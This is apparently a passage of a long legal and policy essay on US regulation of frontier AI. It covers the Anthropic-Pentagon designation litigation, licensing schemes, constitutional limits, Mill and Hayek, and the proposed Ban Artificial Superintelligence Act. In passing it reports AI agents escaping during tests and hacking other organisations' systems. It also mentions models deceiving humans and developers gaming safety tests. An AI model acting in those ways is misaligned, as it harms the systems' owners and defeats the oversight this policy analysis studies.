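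Lin's account makes this evidence look weaker. The refusals she describes happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation. Anthropic could train a future model to enforce its contract, as Katsas said, but the Pentagon would test that model first and could decline to install it.

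According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority also reasoned that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing every system that used Claude, and that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have harmed Anthropic's reputation just as much. Because officials needed to act quickly, letting Anthropic contest the decision afterwards satisfied due process. The majority rejected the First Amendment claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his views.

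Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She reasoned that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts and should cover only similar acts, carried out through deception. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defense secretary's terms or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says her dissent dealt entirely with this question, so it offers Anthropic little help on free speech or due process. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court.

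Henderson's reading is better. The majority's definition could cover almost any software supplier, so it does little to limit the official who applies it. National Law Review gives the example of a company that can cut off a customer for not paying.

### Why the results differ

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's orders, and the Section 3252 designation | The FASCSA designation |
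| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes, because the statute refers to an "adversary" | No, because the statute covers "any person" who may manipulate a product |
| Why did the government act? | Mainly to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic need a hearing first? | Yes | No |

The statutes differ in wording, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling. The two courts also reviewed different measures, so a judge could think the boycott was vindictive and still let the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems.

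But these differences do not explain the whole disagreement. Hegseth issued the Section 3252 and FASCSA designations on the same day and over the same dispute, yet Lin held that the Section 3252 designation was retaliation. Her view is more convincing, because Michael's memo listed Anthropic's conduct in the press as a source of risk. Katsas's explanation fits a decision to stop buying Claude better than a decision to label Anthropic a threat.

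The courts also disagreed about how much procedural errors matter. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority called any shortcomings harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. This reasoning favors officials who have already made up their minds. Lin refused to assume that Hegseth would have ignored accurate information about how Claude works.

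Both disputes continue. On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, preferably before all the court's active judges. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

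In California, the government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, and the Ninth Circuit paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit. In August, Lin ruled that the injunction should be permanent, so the government would have to appeal that ruling to undo it. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies may use Claude.

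### Forcing a developer to supply a model

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept and prioritise orders needed for national defense. As Lin observed, the law was an odd alternative to the blacklisting because using it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.

The Act would have given the Pentagon a reasonable argument for getting an existing version of Claude ahead of other customers, but it is less clear that the Act could have removed Anthropic's conditions. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its two limits are regular terms, and that a Claude retrained for autonomous weapons is a product it does not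 supply. The government could change those rules, but a court might still doubt that Congress meant a power over orders to include the power to make a company redesign its products.

Anthropic could also raise a constitutional objection based on *303 Creative*, which held that Colorado could not compel a website designer to create sites celebrating same-sex weddings. The argument would be that a developer may refuse to train a model to act against the developer's convictions, just as a designer may refuse to create a message that violates hers. Neither court ruled on this argument.

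The compelled-speech argument is strongest where the government wants to control what a model expresses. An order to train Claude to praise the president's foreign policy would closely resemble an order to write a speech, but an order to make Claude better at guiding a drone would not, because selecting a target doesn't communicate anything to anyone. Surveillance falls in between, since Claude might write reports about the people it monitors, but only officials would read them and nobody would take them for Anthropic's opinions.

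Colorado had also conceded that the designer's websites would be expressive. The government would surely dispute that a military model is expressive, and it could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, in which law schools objected to hosting military recruiters because of the ban on openly gay soldiers. The Supreme Court held that Congress could require the schools to host the recruiters, because hosting them did not mean endorsing the policy and the schools remained free to criticise it. An order to hand over an existing model without usage limits looks more like *FAIR* than *303 Creative*. Anthropic would have a better claim against an order to retrain the model, because its employees would have to rewrite the guidance that shapes Claude's answers.

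Safety advocates should be wary of the broad argument that every choice in training is protected expression. Under that argument, a developer that believed in unrestricted access to knowledge could refuse to train its model to withhold instructions for making a virus. A narrower rule would protect developers from having to build the government's opinions into a model but still allow rules about what the model can physically do or help others do.

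### What a safety regulator can still do

Neither retaliation law nor due process would prevent Congress from requiring every frontier developer to accept audits or meet a security standard. A general law does not become retaliation because some of the companies it covers have criticised the government, and Congress can pass it without a separate hearing for each company. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the Supreme Court let Colorado raise the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing every owner, because individual hearings are impractical when a rule affects many people.

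The protections matter when officials single out one company. Suppose an agency suspends a model a day after the developer's chief executive calls the agency incompetent. Despite the suspicious timing, the agency should win if the model had failed a published test and the agency had suspended two other companies' models for the same result. Its case would be much weaker if an official had announced the suspension before ordering the test. Except in an emergency, the agency should also show the developer its unclassified evidence and let it reply before acting, a step the Commerce Department skipped in its June export order.

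These rights can also protect a developer's own safety limits. Under Lin's ruling, a company may publicly explain why it won't let the military use its model in a certain way. Officials may buy from a competitor instead, but they may not punish the company for speaking.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling weakens that protection, because training a model to refuse a task can now count as manipulating it. Training a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons would fit the same definition, even if a safety law required it. The defense secretary would still have to find that excluding the model was necessary for national security, but courts defer heavily to such findings. Congress could remove the danger by amending FASCSA to exclude safeguards a supplier has openly disclosed.

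## Licensing AI development and official discretion

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic from military work, but it could not stop the company from training models or selling them to private customers. An agency that licensed AI development could block both. How much discretion its officials have largely determines whether such a power is lawful and whether a classical liberal could accept it.

### How a licence could work

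No American law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. The hypothetical scheme below takes its thresholds and most of its tests from Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026). Its two stages come from nuclear regulation, which requires one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

- A developer must apply if it trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.
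- Before training starts, the agency checks the company's security against theft and its plan for testing the model.
- Before release, the agency checks test results on biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, along with an independent evaluator's report.
- The agency may refuse a licence if tests are missing, if the evaluator had a conflict of interest or too little access, or if the model would still pose a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place.
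- The agency may revoke a licence on the same grounds after a hearing, or suspend it at once in an emergency. Every licence expires after two years.

Under Anthropic's milder proposal, a developer could release a model without applying for a licence, and the agency could step in if it found one of these faults. It could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. The two designs differ most when the agency does nothing, because the model then stays on sale under Anthropic's plan but off the market under licensing. A hostile or understaffed agency could therefore block a release under licensing by leaving the application unread.

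Bills in Congress also would not license developers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would license the outside organisations that assess developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft under which the government could block a release and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. California officials recommended a similar emergency power in November. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order to halt a model would take effect immediately, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift it once the danger had passed.

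The federal government may already run an informal licensing system. The June executive order made federal review of new models voluntary. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for the review but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. After the export order against Anthropic, a developer would have good reason to fear the consequences of declining review.

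### Licences as prior restraints

Mark and Scher examine two policies, licensing and classifying AI research as secret. Alex Mark, a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did the legal analysis and most of the writing. Aaron Scher, his mentor, works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The paper does not argue for a halt, and MIRI's page for it says that Mark is not an employee and that the topic is outside its team's expertise. Still, Mark and Scher call both measures "sound policies", so their warnings about legal obstacles are more persuasive than their confidence that licensing would survive in court.

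If courts decide that the First Amendment protects a model's software or output, Mark and Scher expect them to treat a release licence as an "administrative" prior restraint. Like film licensing under *Freedman*, the scheme would need clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Mark and Scher go too far in suggesting that these safeguards are unnecessary when a licensing rule does not depend on the content of speech. They cite *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), in which the Supreme Court upheld a permit requirement for large events in Chicago's parks, but the Court still required adequate standards and effective judicial review.

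The paper doesn't resolve who should bear the burden of proof. One of its templates for AI licensing is the Food and Drug Administration, which makes a company show that a drug is safe before selling it. If releasing a model is speech, the government would instead have to show that the model is dangerous. If tests on a new model were inconclusive, an agency that followed the drug approach would refuse the licence, while one that followed the First Amendment approach would have to grant it.

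Legislators could reduce the conflict by requiring the developer to run the tests, which regulates conduct, and requiring the agency to use the results to defend any refusal in court. That would let some doubtful models through, which is a serious drawback if the doubt concerns a pandemic.

### Classifying AI research

Congress could pass a law based on the Atomic Energy Act to make methods of training dangerous AI models secret. Under that Act, information about designing nuclear weapons is what lawyers call "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private scientist works it out without government help.

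As Mark and Scher explain, a secrecy label does not itself stop anyone from publishing, so the constitutional question would arise when the government tried to enforce it. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government asked the courts to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War and lost. The paper's test of direct, immediate and irreparable harm comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion in that case. It therefore has less authority than the paper implies, but any test the Court used would probably be very demanding.

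The paper said in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government has better evidence now, because an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face the following summer, but that incident only shows what a running model can do. To suppress a paper on a training method, the government would have to connect the publication itself to a disaster, even though a reader would still need chips, data and engineers to use the method.

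Secrecy would also be harder to maintain than it was for nuclear weapons. The physics behind the atomic bomb was largely public before World War II, and the difficulty of obtaining the materials did much to keep the weapons from spreading. Some AI research can be done and shared on ordinary computers. A secrecy law might therefore heavily burden honest researchers without reliably keeping methods from people who ignore it.

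### Which agency, and how fast

A licensing agency would need clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not make power companies shift from coal towards other energy sources, because Congress had not clearly authorised a policy of such economic importance. Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes.

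No existing agency has the power to license frontier models, according to Mark and Scher. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes voluntary standards and cannot enforce them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, and nobody challenged it before President Trump revoked it. But Mark and Scher think a law written to secure military supplies is a poor basis for restricting software. Congress could remove this objection by passing a statute that plainly specified which models an agency could block.

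Speed is harder to legislate. A significant rule normally goes to the White House budget office for up to 90 days, to the public for 30 to 60 days of comment, and back to the budget office for up to 90 more. Those steps can take seven or eight months, not counting drafting time. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs how agencies collect information from companies, can add a separate process. According to the paper, that process can take up to 208 days, but the steps it lists add up to 268 once the budget office's review is included. An agency might finish a rule about one generation of models after developers have released the next.

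The agency must also justify its rules with evidence, or a court may strike them down as arbitrary. A compute threshold that was reasonable in January could be arbitrary by December if developers found ways to train equally dangerous models with less compute. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI licensing from budget office review and public comment. They note that agencies can already skip public comment for good cause, but a judge struck down the government's pandemic mask rule for public transport partly because officials had misused that exception.

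A complete exemption from public comment would be a mistake, because comments let small developers and outside researchers point out errors, and the process gives companies notice of the rules they will face. A better statute would let the agency update a test immediately but require it to take comments afterwards. The change would be cancelled after six months unless the agency had answered them.

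### When a developer's interest vests

Procedural due process protects a developer only when the government would deprive it of liberty or property. Mark and Scher take their main example from *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972). David Roth taught at a Wisconsin state university on a one-year contract, which the university declined to renew, giving no reason. The Supreme Court held that he was not entitled to a hearing because he had only hoped for another year, and a property interest requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement" under some law or contract.

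The government usually has to do more before it takes away a licence that a person already holds. Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver involved in an accident, regardless of fault, unless the driver posted money to cover possible claims. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court required the state to first hold a hearing on whether there was a reasonable possibility that the driver was liable.

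In the hypothetical scheme, a developer that has a release licence resembles the Georgia driver and would normally get a hearing before losing it, while a developer applying to train its first model resembles Roth after his contract ran out. Many cases will fall between these two. For example, a company might spend $300 million on data and engineers before training begins, then claim that this gave it a right to continue. According to the paper, courts would probably reject that claim, but legislators should state exactly when an entitlement begins and make licences expire, so that no developer acquires a permanent entitlement.

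If an entitlement exists, courts decide how much procedure it requires by weighing the three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976): the importance of the private interest, the chance that more procedure would prevent a mistake, and the burden on the government. When a model is commercially valuable and the dispute is a technical one about test results, these factors favour a hearing before revocation. In an emergency, they favour suspending the model before a hearing.

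Under this approach, due process protects developers least when officials have the most freedom to act unfairly. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Court said that a benefit is not an entitlement if officials may grant or deny it at their discretion. If a statute requires the agency to license any model that passes five named tests, an applicant whose model passes has a strong claim to a hearing. If the statute instead lets the agency license a model when it considers this to be in the public interest, the applicant has almost no claim to one.

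Equal protection offers developers only limited help. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Court let a homeowner sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of land in return for a water connection when it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. A developer could bring a similar claim if the agency refused its model but approved a rival's with the same test results. But the agency would need only a rational reason for the difference, and an official applying a vague standard could usually find one.

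### Mill on trade and prevention

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill did not think this "harm principle" protected commerce, though people who object to AI regulation sometimes cite it. He wrote that "trade is a social act", since anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests. Mill favoured free trade because he thought it produced cheaper and better goods. He considered restrictions on trade unwise when they failed to achieve their purpose, but did not think they violated individual liberty in principle.

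Selling access to a chatbot and training a model to sell are both trade in Mill's sense, so a developer cannot claim that Mill's principle puts its business beyond regulation. But it can fairly cite his warning that the government's power to prevent crime is "far more liable to be abused" than its power to punish. Mill reasoned that officials can describe almost any innocent activity as making some crime easier. The warning applies very well to a general-purpose AI model, which can help with nearly every legal activity and many illegal ones.

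Mill worked through the problem using the sale of poisons, which people bought for useful purposes as well as for murder. He accepted warning labels but rejected requiring every buyer to have a doctor's certificate, because this would make poison expensive for honest buyers and sometimes impossible to get. He preferred to make sellers record the buyer's name and address, the amount and the stated purpose, which would make poisoners easier to catch with little burden on honest buyers.

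An AI rule comparable to Mill's register of poison buyers would let ordinary customers use most of a model freely but make the developer verify and record who uses its most advanced abilities in virology or hacking. Mill would probably prefer that to a licence for every large model. But his solution depends on catching the poisoner, who in his day could kill only a few people before being caught. A record of buyers does less good after an epidemic has begun, and it is useless if a model acts without any buyer's instructions. Mill also said that officials need not wait for a crime when they see someone evidently preparing one. A failed safety test is weaker evidence, since it shows that a model could help an attacker without showing that any attacker exists.

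Classifying AI research raises a different issue for Mill, because publishing a scientific paper isn't mainly trade. He thought the freedom to publish opinions was almost as important as the freedom to think, and practically inseparable from it. He would have allowed punishment for words that incite an immediate attack, but a paper on training methods doesn't incite one. His principles therefore give much stronger grounds for objecting to classifying AI research than to licensing AI products.

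### Hayek on rules and discretion

The economist Friedrich Hayek was more suspicious of government than Mill, but in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) he still accepted some safety regulation, such as bans on certain poisons and limits on working hours, provided that the benefits exceeded the costs. Above all, he wanted the government to act under "rules fixed and announced beforehand", so that people could predict how it would use its power and plan their lives accordingly. He objected to officials deciding each case by what seems best at the time, because such decisions inevitably favour some people over others.

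In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek accepted that the state could license some trades, such as selling poisons or firearms, and admit only qualified people. But he held that everyone who met the qualifications must have a right to enter the trade and be able to enforce that right in an independent court.

The hypothetical AI licence partly meets this condition. A company can know in advance whether it has completed the required tests and whether its evaluator owns shares in the business, but not whether an official will think the remaining risk "significant". The agency could make that judgement more predictable by publishing a pass mark. To use invented figures, it could require a model to refuse 99 percent of a set of dangerous requests after professional testers had spent 200 hours trying to break its safeguards. The agency would have to keep the requests secret, or developers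 could train models to pass the test without making them safer, but it could still publish the pass mark, as school examiners do.

Washington's unpublished framework fails Hayek's test because developers cannot obey rules they haven't seen. The June export order, which Rozenshtein calls "standardless", also fails it.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek also objected that a central planner cannot collect all the facts that millions of people use in their own work, such as which machine is idle or which customer will wait. This argument is powerful against an agency that decides which AI products the economy needs, but weaker against one that checks whether a model explains how to culture a virus, since an expert can find that out by testing the model. Developers cannot claim to know much more about this danger than the agency does, because they cannot read a model's abilities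 from its weights.

The table compares a licence with two other ways to control the same risk.

| Rule | On Mill's principles | On Hayek's principles |
|---|---|---|
| A licence before release | Permissible for a trade, but it burdens harmless developers and invites abuse | Acceptable if anyone who meets published conditions has a right to a licence |
| Liability for harm caused by carelessness | Avoids the dangers of preventive power, but may come too late | Applies equally to all, though a developer may not know what counts as careless until it is sued |
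| A published safety standard | Preventive, but leaves a company free to sell once it complies | The best fit, if the standard is stable and doesn't dictate methods |

A published standard does best overall, but nobody yet knows how to write one that will reliably identify a dangerous model a year from now, so an agency will need some discretion to respond to dangers the standard missed. Hayek's principles suggest limiting that discretion to temporary orders that a court reviews quickly, and adding the new danger to the published standard as soon as possible.

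### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, defends a more permissive view in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that those who want to stop them should bear the burden of proof. He thinks society learns more from trial and error than from forecasts, and that a government that plans for every worst case will also prevent the best outcomes. He attributes the internet's growth to the American government's decision in the 1990s not to make entrepreneurs ask permission. For most problems, he would rely on lawsuits, existing consumer law and public education.

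His argument is convincing for most uses of AI. A bad tutoring app wastes some students' time, its customers leave, and competitors learn from its failure. Requiring a licence would prevent little harm and might keep out the company with the better app.

Trial and error works less well if the first error could kill a million people. Thierer allows for precaution where a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so he largely accepts this in principle. The dispute is about what evidence should trigger the exception and who should judge it. A regulator who applies a strong presumption in favour of innovation would leave an untested model alone, but the presumption gives little guidance about a model that has failed a test of whether it helps users make biological weapons. If the government is not allowed to require the test, it may never learn that the exception applies.

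### Ball's case for regulating companies

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, starts from similar beliefs but reaches a different conclusion. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls himself a classical liberal who opposes nearly all AI regulation, including pauses and bans. He makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, partly because liability can't deter a company from causing more damage than it could pay for. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, he writes, a company worth $800 billion would go bankrupt long before it had paid.

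Ball also fears the government, and expects national security officials to try to monopolise advanced AI once they understand it. He thinks libertarians who deny the danger will have no say in how the state responds, and would rather give the state a limited role now. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. Developers who chose to be certified by one of these bodies would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models.

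Private certification would put some distance between developers and politicians, but certifiers that depend on developers for business would have a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping" by companies, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Protection from lawsuits makes the problem worse, because a victim of a badly certified model might have nobody to sue. The framework would not give developers immunity for complying with its rules.

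In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. One advantage is that a duty on the company can cover its security and its internal use of unreleased models. The best objection is that a model's danger doesn't always depend on its developer's size. If training becomes cheap enough, a small company could build a model that helps with bioweapons and publish its weights without meeting a threshold based on revenue or spending. Adding a test of what the model can do, as Anthropic suggests for the future, could address this, but the law would then regulate models as well as companies.

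Ball's focus on companies also shapes his view of free speech. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by thezvi, reprints posts in which Ball urges lawyers to develop First Amendment arguments against government control of models. Ball accepts that such arguments would limit regulation, but he denies that they would rule out the softer kind he supports, because he would regulate the laboratories rather than their models. Someone whose greatest fear is a state monopoly on AI can reasonably give up some safety rules in exchange for a right that would stop officials from switching off a model they dislike.

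He may underestimate that drawback. Many duties on companies require them to publish something, and xAI's lawsuit against California shows that a developer can challenge these duties as compelled speech. Stronger protection for model output would also make it harder to block a release after a failed test, when regulating the company alone is least likely to be enough.

### Amodei's power to block

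Dario Amodei asked for such a power on June 10, two days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that he called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. Rozenshtein quotes him arguing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of models that such testing finds unacceptably risky, with protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

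Anthropic's framework offers several protections for legislators to choose from. The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing test or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, rather than on its own opinion of the danger. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and a developer could get a fast hearing in court. In the strictest version, the agency would have to sue to impose a penalty.

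Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. The proposal's thresholds exempt small competitors, and its penalties rise with worldwide revenue, though the suspicion is natural. A large company might still benefit if rivals avoided growing past the thresholds, or if its former employees came to run the evaluators.

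A better objection is that the proposal only moves discretion from the agency to the evaluator, since someone must still decide whether a risk is "significant". Voters can't remove an evaluator, and a developer will often have chosen it. The limit on the agency could also be dangerous. Suppose an intelligence service learns that a terrorist group has found a way past a model's safeguards, but the evaluator has already reported that the risk is low. On a strict reading of the framework, the agency could do nothing until the evaluator changed its assessment. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which favours mandatory vetting, proposes that officials consult the intelligence agencies before a release, and that any decision to block a model be temporary and as reversible as possible.

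Congress could combine these ideas by letting the agency act on its own evidence in an emergency, but only for a few days unless a judge agrees. One of Anthropic's options is a version of this, in which emergency measures lapse if a court does not uphold them in time. Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have suspended Fable on a Friday evening in June, but it would then have had to show a judge its evidence the following week or lift the suspension.

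## Proposals to ban or freeze frontier AI development

A licensing system lets a developer continue once it satisfies the agency, but in autumn 2026 critics of the industry tried to stop some development outright. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI, while nonprofits and state officials asked judges to freeze or restrict work on new models. Congress could justify a halt with much less evidence than a judge would need to order one.

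### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, which would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

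The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The ban covers use inside the company as well as public release. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five of the traits:

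- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development;
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

Development of advanced AI would pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get the department's approval before releasing it.

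Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that this means forced dissolution.

In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, but President Trump could veto the bill. He told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Casar said in November that the next Congress should prioritize a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds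 better AI.

### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Reason argues that it would, citing the sponsors' own release, which says that existing models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of banned traits. The article also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

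Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and a court could read it more narrowly than Reason does. "Automate" might mean doing all AI research without people, in which case a model that only writes code for a human's experiment would be legal. But the bill also covers models that greatly accelerate research, and any one trait triggers the ban. Reason is probably right about the strongest current models. If so, the bill would shut down products that people already use, which would make it much more vulnerable in court than a ban on future systems.

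### Acting on a forecast

An economic liberty challenge to the ban would almost certainly fail under rational-basis review, as would a challenge to a cap on training compute. Congress also has some evidence to support its fears. MeriTalk lists the incidents that Sanders's office cited, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got onto the internet during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Experts disagree about whether such failures could lead to a catastrophe, but in *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007) the Supreme Court said that legislatures have wide discretion where science is uncertain.

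Reason objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. This is a weak constitutional argument, since the law already forbids people to keep homemade nerve gas even if they never use it, but it is a better argument to put to legislators. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, similarly argues for enforcing existing laws against fraud and hacking, and adds that Chinese companies would keep developing these systems. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but opposes a permanent ban by one country. A judge applying rational-basis review would leave these policy arguments to Congress.

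The penalty for companies is more open to legal challenge. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to let the government keep $357,144 from a man who had failed to report that he was taking it abroad, because the penalty was grossly disproportionate to the offence. A company facing dissolution for recklessly keeping one banned model could make the same argument, though it would first have to persuade a court that dissolution counts as a fine.

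### Vagueness

A criminal law violates due process if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it lets prosecutors decide whom to charge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and guess how dangerous it was. The Court distinguished this from laws under which a jury assesses the risk of what the defendant actually did.

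The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence has the vagueness that the Court found in *Johnson*, because a prosecutor would have to predict which traits lead to a kind of machine nobody has built. The list of six traits is less vague, because a jury can look at what a particular model does. A court might therefore strike the general phrase and keep the list.

The definition of superintelligence does not specify which humans a model must outperform. A model that beats the average adult at 90 of 100 kinds of mental task, but the best human expert at only 40, would exceed human performance "across most domains" by the first standard but not the second. The number of domains is also arbitrary, since testers could count mathematics as one domain or as twenty.

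Other definitions avoid some of these problems but conflict with one another. A Future of Life Institute petition, quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, sets the threshold at AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A 2025 Senate bill, summarised in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would look for systems that match or exceed human cognition in most domains and can operate alone for long periods. Sanders and Casar have also changed their own wording. Three weeks before they introduced their bill, their definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* included AI that merely matches humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

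Raus says that no technical, scientific or legal definition of superintelligence exists. This claim is too strong, because Congress can write its own definition, and disagreement among experts would not make a clear one invalid. Congress could, for example, tell the department to publish a list of tests, the group of people to use for comparison, and a pass mark.

Vagueness is also different from breadth. Read literally, the deception trait would ban a poker program that bluffs, which would be absurd, but its meaning is clear enough. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court said that people whose conduct a law plainly covers cannot complain that it is vague as applied to others. If Reason is right that the research trait clearly covers today's best models, their developers would have a weak vagueness claim. A company with a less capable model, which helps engineers somewhat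 but might not "greatly" speed up their work, would have a stronger one.

The recklessness requirement gives some protection to people who had no idea that a model was dangerous, but little to an engineer who knows that her model is powerful and can't work out whether the law prohibits it.

### Free inquiry and access to existing models

The Supreme Court has never recognised a general constitutional right to conduct research. The First Amendment protects a scientist who publishes a theory of machine intelligence, but training a model to test the theory is largely conduct, which the government can regulate as it regulates experiments with dangerous germs.

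The ban could still damage research that its supporters want. Safety researchers sometimes train a small model to deceive people so that they can learn how to detect deception. Read literally, the bill would make that experiment a crime, and a foundation that paid for it could be guilty too. Congress should exempt such work, though courts applying rational-basis review would not require it to.

People who already use the banned models to read, write and learn have a stronger free speech claim. Two Supreme Court decisions indicate how courts might rule on it. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, because it blocked far more speech than protecting children required. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but upheld a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner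 sold it. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted Congress's prediction that China might misuse Americans' data.

*TikTok* would help the government defend a ban on future systems, since nobody relies on them yet and courts give weight to Congress's predictions about national security. Shutting down every current model that has one listed trait looks more like the law struck down in *Packingham*. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters would lose it because the same model can also speed up AI research, even if a filter or a limit on computing time would have prevented its use for research.

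### Breweries, eagle feathers and model weights

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877. Kansas then adopted prohibition and made brewing beer a crime. The building was worth about $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for any other purpose. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him no compensation, because a law that forbids a harmful use still lets the owner keep his property and use it in other ways.

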